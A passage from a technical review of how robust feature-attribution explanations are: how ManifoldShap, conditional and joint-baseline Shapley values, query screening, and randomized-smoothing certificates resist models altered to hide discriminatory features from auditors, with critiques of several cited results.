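| Marginal | Altered | 0, 0.6 | 0.2, −0.6 |
| Conditional | Either | 0.47, 0.13 | −0.2, −0.2 |
| ManifoldShap | Either | 0.6, 0 | −0.2, −0.2 |

For the first applicant, ManifoldShap recovers the original marginal scores exactly, while the conditional version gives home ownership some credit because it is correlated with having a mortgage. For the second applicant, ManifoldShap also wrongly gives home ownership credit. Once home ownership is fixed at "no", the only realistic value for mortgage is "no", so home ownership gets half the credit.

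Taufiq and colleagues prove that a feature the model ignores always scores zero if $Z$ is a box, meaning the values allowed for one feature don't depend on the others. They defend nonzero scores in other cases by pointing out that a model ignoring a feature can agree everywhere on $Z$ with one that uses it. This defense is fair for an auditor who cares only about real applicants, but an engineer who can read the original model's code would still call the score wrong.

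### Two guarantees

The first guarantee uses a definition of robustness from Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. It allows two models to differ more where data are rarer. If $p$ is the density of the data and

$$\max_x \, |f_1(x) - f_2(x)| \, p(x) \le \delta,$$

then $v(S)$ must not differ between the models by more than $T\delta$, for some fixed $T$. Let $Z$ be the region where $p(x) > \varepsilon$. Inside it, the models can differ by at most $\delta/\varepsilon$, and an average over the region can't differ by more than that, so ManifoldShap meets the definition with $T = 1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, $v(S)$ changes by at most 0.01. A Shapley value averages differences between two such values, so it can change by up to twice as much.

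A lower threshold $\varepsilon$ admits more mixtures and weakens the guarantee. The threshold also depends on units, since recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the density by 1,000. Taufiq and colleagues therefore choose the threshold so that the region contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9 percent.

Their second guarantee allows two models to differ by any amount outside $Z$. If the models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, then $v_Z(S)$ also differs by at most $\delta$, so the constant is 1. They prove that the marginal, interventional and conditional versions all lack this property when $Z$ leaves out any share of the data.

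The conditional version fails even though it averages only over realistic cases. $Z$ might leave out, say, 0.1 percent of real cases, and under the definition, the model's scores for those cases can change without limit. This matters less for a model that outputs probabilities, because 0.1 percent of cases can move its average prediction by at most 0.001. The effect can be larger for someone with unusual features, whose few comparable cases may all lie outside $Z$.

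Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give a more favorable result for the conditional version. They show that, for $d$ features, replacing $f$ with $f'$ changes the vector of Shapley values by at most

$$2\sqrt{d} \; \max |f - f'|$$

The marginal version takes the maximum over all possible inputs, while the conditional version takes it only over inputs that occur in the data, where a manipulator has to keep the two models' outputs close anyway.

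Lin and colleagues also studied small changes to the input. If the model's steepness never exceeds $L$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes marginal Shapley values by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,Lr$. This guarantee can hold for a ReLU network despite its kinks, but not for a tree, because its output jumps. A comparable guarantee for gradient explanations requires a limit on curvature. In the conditional version, a further term is added to $L$, because changing a known feature also changes which cases are comparable. For two normally distributed features and a model with outputs between −1 and 1, that term is about 2.5 at a correlation of 0.85 and about 10 at 0.99. The conditional version therefore has the stronger guarantee against model manipulation but the weaker one against input manipulation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these worst-case bounds are often much larger than the changes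 they measured.

### How ManifoldShap performed

In their main synthetic test, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned the first feature and ignored the second. The altered model added five times the second feature to this output, but only outside a region that held 99.9 percent of the data. They explained predictions at 500 points and counted how often each method ranked the irrelevant second feature first.

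| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | Over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

ManifoldShap had the lowest error rate of any method on the altered model, but on the original model it made mistakes that interventional Shapley values avoided. Conditional Shapley values did even worse on the original model, ranking the irrelevant feature first for more than 30 percent of points.

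The second guarantee allows no change when the two models agree throughout $Z$, so the rise from 4 to 10 percent probably comes from error in estimating the region. Taufiq and colleagues estimated it with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns an approximate density.

Further tests used 100, 200 and 500 features, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. After the model was changed outside its data, interventional Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature first for more than 90 percent of points. ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first for more than 80 percent of points, and conditional Shapley values did so for less than half.

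Two further tests used real data with race as the sensitive feature. COMPAS describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with 52 features. Communities and Crime describes US communities with 128 features, and the percentage of white residents stands in for race. In both tests, the classifier's decisions inside the estimated data region depended only on the sensitive feature. The researchers changed its behavior outside that region and added two columns correlated with race, which the classifier did not use inside the region.

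ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 cases in each dataset and never ranked an added column first. The interventional and conditional versions ranked an added column first more often than race. The interventional version failed because the model had been changed outside the data, and the conditional version failed because the added columns were correlated with race.

These results probably overstate how well ManifoldShap would work in a real audit. As Taufiq and colleagues describe the tests, the alteration and the defense use the same estimate of the data region. A real auditor would have to draw the region's boundary without knowing where the model's owner had drawn theirs, and any altered behavior inside the auditor's region would affect the scores.

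### The cost of choosing a region

Shrinking the region $Z$ gives better protection against changes to the model outside its data, but it makes the explanations less accurate. Taufiq and colleagues shrank $Z$ in steps on data that followed a sine wave. When $Z$ held only 80 percent of the data, the scores for an irrelevant feature were no longer centered on zero. When two features had a correlation of 0.99, the region was so thin that ManifoldShap gave much the same scores as the conditional version.

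In the extreme case, the data lie exactly on a flat surface, as the bank's loan data do. One applicant's income almost never matches another's tax, so the probability in the denominator of $v_Z$ is zero and ManifoldShap is undefined. An auditor could accept mixtures whose tax is within 0.01 of the 40 percent rule, but the version of the loan model with a multiple of 1,000 can change the score by 10 inside that band. Tangent-space projection avoids this problem here because the multiple cancels exactly.

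Thin regions also make sampling slow. One way to compute ManifoldShap is to draw mixtures until one lands in $Z$, which takes about 100 draws per usable query if only 1 percent of mixtures are realistic. Checking whether a draw is in $Z$ doesn't require querying the model, so the extra draws add computing time but no model queries.

### When correlated features should share credit

Taufiq and colleagues count it as an error when a feature the model doesn't use receives credit, but an investigator looking for discrimination may want such features to receive it. If the bank's model uses the applicant's title instead of gender, marginal Shapley values for a man give gender 0 and title 0.9. The conditional version gives each 0.45, and so does ManifoldShap, because no realistic input combines one gender with the other's title. The marginal scores identify the column the model uses, but the conditional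 and ManifoldShap scores are better evidence of how it treats women.

Conditional Shapley values are hard to compute, which is the main practical objection to them. Few applicants have exactly the same income, so the applicant in question may be the only one to average over. If the auditor then uses the applicant's own score as the average, every feature gets equal credit. A popular alternative is to train a second network to predict the model's output from partial inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that this gives the same useless result if the network fits its training data perfectly.

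Olsen and Christensen shortened the computation with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without retraining. On an eight-feature dataset about abalone, a shellfish, it lowered the estimation error by about 3 percent from the previous best method and cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes. The times are only loosely comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older method on an ordinary one. With 14 features, the exact calculation involves 16,384 sets of known features, and explaining 162 people still took up to three days. TabPFN was also slightly less accurate than tree-based estimators when the model being explained was made of trees, as is usual in lending. Olsen and Christensen did not measure resistance to manipulation.

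### Weighting outputs by how common they are

Yeh and colleagues proposed joint baseline Shapley, which multiplies the model's output by the density of the data at the same point:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Here $x'$ is a baseline input. Outputs for unrealistic mixtures hardly count because their density is close to zero. The method meets the first definition of robustness with $T = 1$, because that definition limits changes in the product of output and density.

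They tested it on a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 and relied partly on sex. They retrained the network to behave differently outside the data while giving the same prediction for more than 99 percent of test cases. The average score for sex then became negative under the baseline and marginal versions and fell by more than half under two conditional estimates, but only slightly under joint baseline Shapley. For one of the conditional estimates, however, Yeh and colleagues left the census model alone and altered the auditor's second network, which a model's owner normally could not do.

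Taufiq and colleagues object that the method explains $f(x)\,p(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. Their example is the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$ with two independent standard normal features. The density is proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2} e^{-x_2^2/2}$, so $x_1$ cancels in the product. A version of joint baseline Shapley that averages over many baselines then gives all the credit to $x_2$, which the model does not use.

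Image results from Yeh and colleagues support this objection. In a pixel-removal test where lower scores are better, joint baseline Shapley did best when they measured the product of the model's output and the density, scoring 0.207 to baseline Shapley's 0.270. It did worse when they measured the output alone, scoring 0.549 to 0.504. ManifoldShap uses the density only to decide whether to include a mixture, so it also depends less on an accurate density estimate.

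### Repairing or screening the queries

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) reviews three other designs that keep LIME or SHAP but make the queries more realistic, which reduces the effect of off-data changes. Neighborhood SHAP fills in features from cases similar to the one it explains, though it isn't clear which properties of Shapley values it keeps. CLIME restricts LIME's samples with rules that an expert writes by hand, and it works only with discrete data. EMaP moves inputs in directions chosen to preserve the shape of the data.

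Carmichael and Scheirer screen the model's answers instead. An auditor collects a set of real cases and compares the model's answer to each artificial query with the labels of the most similar real ones. If the disagreement is unusually large, the explainer leaves the answer out as suspicious. In their experiments, this exposed the features that altered models had concealed from LIME and SHAP. The method suits an outside auditor because it needs only query access to the model. However, a suspicious answer doesn't prove intent, because unaltered models can also behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data.

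Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping that a manipulation will rarely mislead both. The combination held up about as well as LIME against weaker manipulations and declined more gradually than LIME against stronger ones. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, they tested only manipulations aimed at LIME or SHAP separately. They also based the design on the mistaken assumption that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1. SHAP values can be negative, as in the mortgage example, and the product of two negative scores is positive, so a feature that lowered the output can seem to have raised it.

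How clear users find an explanation does not indicate how robust it is. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared versions of the Shapley value, including one that draws every absent feature independently of all the others. The analysts in the study rated that version the clearest, although it produces even more unrealistic mixtures than the marginal version.

### Explaining without artificial queries

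*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) makes no artificial queries and uses only predictions that the model has already made. From these it learns one function per feature, so that the sum of the functions for any random subset of features predicts the model's output as well as possible. A feature's score is the value of its function for the case being explained. Changes to the model outside the data can't affect this score, because the method never queries the model there. It also saves the 5,000 queries that LIME needs by default for each explanation, or the 500 that SHAP needs, which are expensive when each one is a paid call to a large language model.

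Rawal and colleagues used a language model to predict court rulings and measured how well each method's scores matched the passages that human annotators had marked as important. Their method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, IG 0.65 and LIME 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method can agree with people without being faithful to the model, since the model may reach its answer in a way that no lawyer would.

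The scores measure how well a feature predicts the output, so correlated features can share credit, as in the conditional version. In the mortgage example, home ownership would look informative because it helps predict who has a mortgage. Past predictions also can't show how the bank's model would respond to a new tax rate, though an artificial query would.

All these designs address changes to the model. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead addresses changes to the input, for classifiers that combine votes from many random subsets of the features. If someone alters a limited number of features to change the predicted label, the method provably ranks at least a certain number of them among the highest-scoring features.

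## Certifying which pixels stay important

A certificate proves that no change to the image below a stated size can have a given effect, whereas tests of smoothing show only that a particular search failed to find a damaging change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels. It treats the attribution method as a black box, so the same procedure works for gradients, Shapley values or any other method that scores pixels.

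### Three labels for every pixel

The procedure replaces the scores with labels:

1. Compute the attribution map and label the top $K$ percent of pixels 1, for important, and the rest 0.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image many times, and compute and label a new map for each noisy copy.
3. Keep a pixel's label if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, where $\tau$ is at least one half.
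4. Abstain on all other pixels.

If $h_i(x)$ is the label of pixel $i$ and $p_i(x)$ is the probability that $h_i(x + \varepsilon) = 1$ for noise $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$, the result is

$$\bar h_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } 1 - p_i(x) > \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This technique is called randomized smoothing. Researchers first used it to certify predicted classes, then extended it to networks that assign each pixel a class, such as road or car. Anani and colleagues apply it to attributions by treating "important" and "not important" as pixel classes.

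The guarantee holds for every change to the image of length less than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is 0.674 and $R$ is about 0.10.

The radius follows from a lemma that Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved for any function with values between 0 and 1. After Gaussian blurring, $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ can change by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ when the input moves by $\delta$. For a pixel certified as important, this gives

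$$\Phi^{-1}\big(p_i(x+\delta)\big) \ge \Phi^{-1}\big(p_i(x)\big) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma} > \Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \frac{R}{\sigma} = 0$$

so $p_i$ stays above one half, and most noisy copies still label the pixel important.

Anani and colleagues state a slightly stronger result, that the procedure's output for a certified pixel stays the same. The proof doesn't support this. A pixel that is labeled important in 76 percent of copies can drop to 51 percent at a distance of 0.10, and the procedure would then abstain. A change within the radius can remove an important pixel's certificate, but it can't make the pixel certified unimportant.

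The radius is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 can alter about 650 of the 150,528 color values in a 224 by 224 image by one intensity level each. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every value by 8 levels, the change was about 12 long, or 120 times the radius. The noise added for this protection is much larger, with a standard deviation of 38 levels.

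### What a hundred noisy copies can prove

Nobody can compute $p_i$ exactly for a deep network, so Anani and colleagues estimate it from 100 noisy copies. They limit the probability of a false certificate to $\alpha = 0.001$, which gives 99.9 percent confidence. This confidence covers only sampling error, not whether the highlighted pixels matter.

A single pixel therefore needs at least 89 votes out of 100 to show that its true share exceeds 0.75, so 76 is not enough. The simplest way to make the confidence cover all 50,176 pixels at once is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of pixels, which raises the requirement to 96 votes.

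A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. With $\tau = 0.95$ the radius would be about 0.25, but Anani and colleagues could certify nothing with their 100 copies, because all 100 would agree 0.6 percent of the time even if the true share were exactly 0.95, and the allowed error is 0.1 percent. Certifying one pixel would take at least 135 copies, all in agreement, or 346 with the correction for the whole image.

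### Twelve methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, so the results may not carry over to images classified with less confidence. They computed attribution maps at both the input and the network's final spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse final-layer maps to the size of the image.

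They measured the share of pixels certified with either label. To test localization, they put four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell in the photograph of the class being explained, where chance is 25 percent. To test faithfulness, they deleted the certified important pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's confidence in the class fell.

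They report most scores as plots. These are the main patterns for ResNet-18:

| Method | Pixels certified at the input | Localization at the input | Localization at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Almost none | Best of the backpropagation methods | About chance |
| IG | Almost none | Below the gradient, above LRP | Good |
| Grad-CAM | Few | Worse than chance | Nearly perfect for the top 10% |
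| LRP | Second most | Nearly perfect for the top 10% | Good |
| RISE | Most | Nearly perfect for the top 10% | Good |

The comparisons among backpropagation methods use a radius of 0.10. LRP's localization improved when the researchers labeled fewer pixels important. The gradient's good score at the input means little, because the localization measure counts only certified pixels. A method that certified only ten pixels, all in the right photograph, would score 100 percent.

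The share of certified pixels can also mislead, because it combines both labels. Suppose a method ranked pixels at random in each noisy copy, and the researchers labeled the top 5 percent important. Each pixel would be labeled unimportant (0) in about 95 percent of the copies, so with enough copies the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant. The plots avoid this problem by showing the two labels separately.

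In the deletion test at the input, confidence dropped most steeply for LRP and RISE and least for Grad-CAM. At the final layer, deleting the first set of pixels changed the prediction for most methods, including the gradient and guided backpropagation. Those two methods' maps there were nearly constant grid patterns, so they were the most stable but uninformative. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid disrupts the network whether or not those pixels matter.

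They conclude that LRP and RISE balance the three measures best. For the transformer, this applies only to RISE, because they did not extend LRP to that architecture. RISE kept its high certification rate on the transformer. The gradient methods again did poorly, and the activation-based methods did worse than on the convolutional networks.

### Why RISE and LRP both do well

RISE only queries the network, while LRP passes scores backward through its layers. Both methods produce scores that change gradually when the image changes.

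RISE scores pixels by averaging the network's outputs over 6,000 randomly masked copies of the image. Unless the network is very steep, a small change in the image changes these outputs, and therefore the scores, only slightly. As with the removal-based methods that Lin and colleagues studied, stability depends on the network's steepness and not its curvature. The masks also start as coarse six-by-six grids, so neighboring pixels get similar scores.

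LRP avoids the gradient's jumps in another way. In most convolutional layers, Anani and colleagues used a rule that divides a unit's score among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. A ReLU unit that is barely on has little score to pass down, so switching it off hardly changes the map. In a gradient, the same unit passes on its full slope until it switches off. These jumps are a better explanation for the poor results of IG and gradient × input than the one Anani and colleagues give, which is that both methods use pixel values. The plain gradient doesn't use pixel values and did just as badly.

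A differentiable model is therefore not enough to make an explanation stable, and certifying an explanation doesn't require one. The certification method uses no derivatives, and its first step turns the map into a function that jumps between 0 and 1. The Gaussian noise makes the probability of each label smooth, just as it gave the decision tree a slope.

### Earlier certificates

In 2019, Levine and colleagues certified how many of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels would stay in the top $K$, and how far an individual pixel could fall in the ranking. They rescaled the gradient's absolute values to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged them over Gaussian noise. If $\bar h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest averaged score, at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay there under any change of length up to $\rho$, provided that

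$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma} \right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while another rises. To certify that at least 60 of the top 100 pixels stay in the top 100, the 60th-highest score must be far enough above the 140th. If fewer than 60 stayed, at least 41 other pixels would have entered the top 100. At least one of those would have come from below rank 140 and overtaken a pixel from the original top 60.

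This gave no useful guarantee for SmoothGrad. With the usual 50 noisy copies, allowing for sampling error alone required a gap of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 8,192 copies reduced the error in each score from 0.395 to 0.031, but the bounds were still poor. Levine and colleagues introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad, which sets the highest scores in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. This produced useful bounds on ImageNet, and Anani and colleagues label their maps in the same way. Capping only the top 1 percent of scores worked almost as well, which suggests that a few huge values had compressed the others into a narrow range.

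Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, instead bounded the cosine similarity between the maps before and after a change, so their certificate concerns the direction of the whole map. They average the attributions over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. Moving the image moves the ball, and only the parts of the two balls that don't overlap can change the average. If no unsmoothed attribution is longer than $M$, the smoothed attribution $h$ moves by at most

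$$a = M \, \frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. From this they derive a minimum cosine similarity of $\|h\| / \sqrt{\|h\|^2 + a^2}$. The method doesn't require second derivatives, so it works on ReLU networks. With 100,000 samples, an ImageNet certificate took about 15 seconds.

But the formula for the cosine is wrong, because it assumes that the worst movement is at right angles to $h$. For $f(x) = |x|$ with $r = 1$, changing the input from −0.25 to 0.25 changes the averaged gradient from −0.25 to 0.25. The cosine similarity is then −1, but the formula guarantees at least 0.45. The correct minimum is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h\|^2}$ if $a$ is smaller than $\|h\|$, and otherwise there is no guarantee. If the original formula gives a value below 0.71, $a$ is larger than $\|h\|$. Wang and Kong report values from 0.17 to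 0.64 for MNIST and ImageNet, where the corrected bound guarantees nothing, though it may still give a guarantee for some individual images. They attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each setting without violating their bound, which shows only that the attacks didn't reach the worst case.

The number of pixels also makes certification harder. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centers are 0.5 apart share almost none of their volume. Uniform noise from such a ball changes each color value by only about 0.009, compared with 0.15 for the Gaussian noise that Anani and colleagues used.

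### What a certificate does not guarantee

The pixel certificate applies to the smoothed, labeled map, and the map of the original image may highlight pixels on which the procedure abstains. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) avoid smoothing and instead measure how stable the original model's prediction is. They keep only the features that an explanation selects, add a few others at random, and estimate how often the prediction stays the same. About 150 samples give this rate to within 0.1 with 90 percent confidence, however many features there are. But the rate is an average, so a deliberately chosen addition could still change the prediction. In one of their examples, adding three features to a LIME explanation changed the prediction from turtle to coral reef.

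A stable map can also be unfaithful, like the gradient's grid patterns at the final layer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on certified predictions, note that a classifier that always returns the same class gets a certificate for every input. They also point out that a certificate doesn't show whether someone altered the input beforehand. If a manipulated scan has a misleading map, the procedure can still certify that map. Certificates based on distance also don't usually cover rotating or shifting an image, which can change many pixel values at once.

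An attacker may also want to change the prediction while keeping the map the same, to hide the features responsible for the error. *EnsembleSHAP* notes that earlier guarantees, including those of Anani and colleagues and of Wang and Kong, mostly address the opposite case, where the prediction stays the same and the explanation changes. Guaranteeing that the map stays the same doesn't help against the first kind of attack, because there the map should change.

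The certificate also does not protect against an altered model. Adding noise to an applicant's data does not change the gradient of the bank's altered loan model, so every noisy copy gives the same labels. If only the feature with the largest score counts as important, then with enough copies the procedure would certify gender as unimportant at any radius.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a related result in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. Two models can give very different weights to an input that is always zero in the test data and still match on accuracy, calibration and every other measure computed from their predictions on those data. They conclude that an auditor needs access to the model's internals. That conclusion is too strong for an auditor who can choose the queries, because setting the input to 1 would reveal the difference.

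The computation required is another limit. Certifying one RISE map takes 100 noisy copies of the image, with 6,000 masked versions of each, or 600,000 runs of the network. LRP needs only 100 forward and backward passes, but requires access to the network's internals.

### Certificates beyond attribution maps

Newer certificates cover other kinds of explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) use software that analyzes a network's weights to prove which pixels can all change at once, within a set limit, without changing the predicted class. The proof applies to the deployed network itself, without smoothing or sampling. The problem is NP-hard, so the software sometimes runs out of time, and the method marks those pixels as unknown instead of counting them as important. It produced readable explanations for a digit classifier with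 about 230,000 ReLUs.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply voting and abstention to circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior. Researchers find a circuit using a set of examples, and swapping a few of them can change the result. The method therefore deletes examples at random, repeats the search many times, and keeps the components on which the searches agree. If each example has a 90 percent chance of deletion and a component needs more than 95 percent of the votes, the certificate covers up to five added, removed or replaced examples. The certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer components than ordinary ones and up to 56 percent higher accuracy, so abstaining on unstable components also removed some that did not help.

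In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on how far a transformer's attention can shift when its word embeddings change slightly. They tested two attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words. For changes of up to 0.0005 in each embedding value, they could certify the main target of one head's attention in all 60 test sentences, but the other's in only one. For deeper layers, they rely on sampled error estimates with a safety margin, which is weaker than a full proof.
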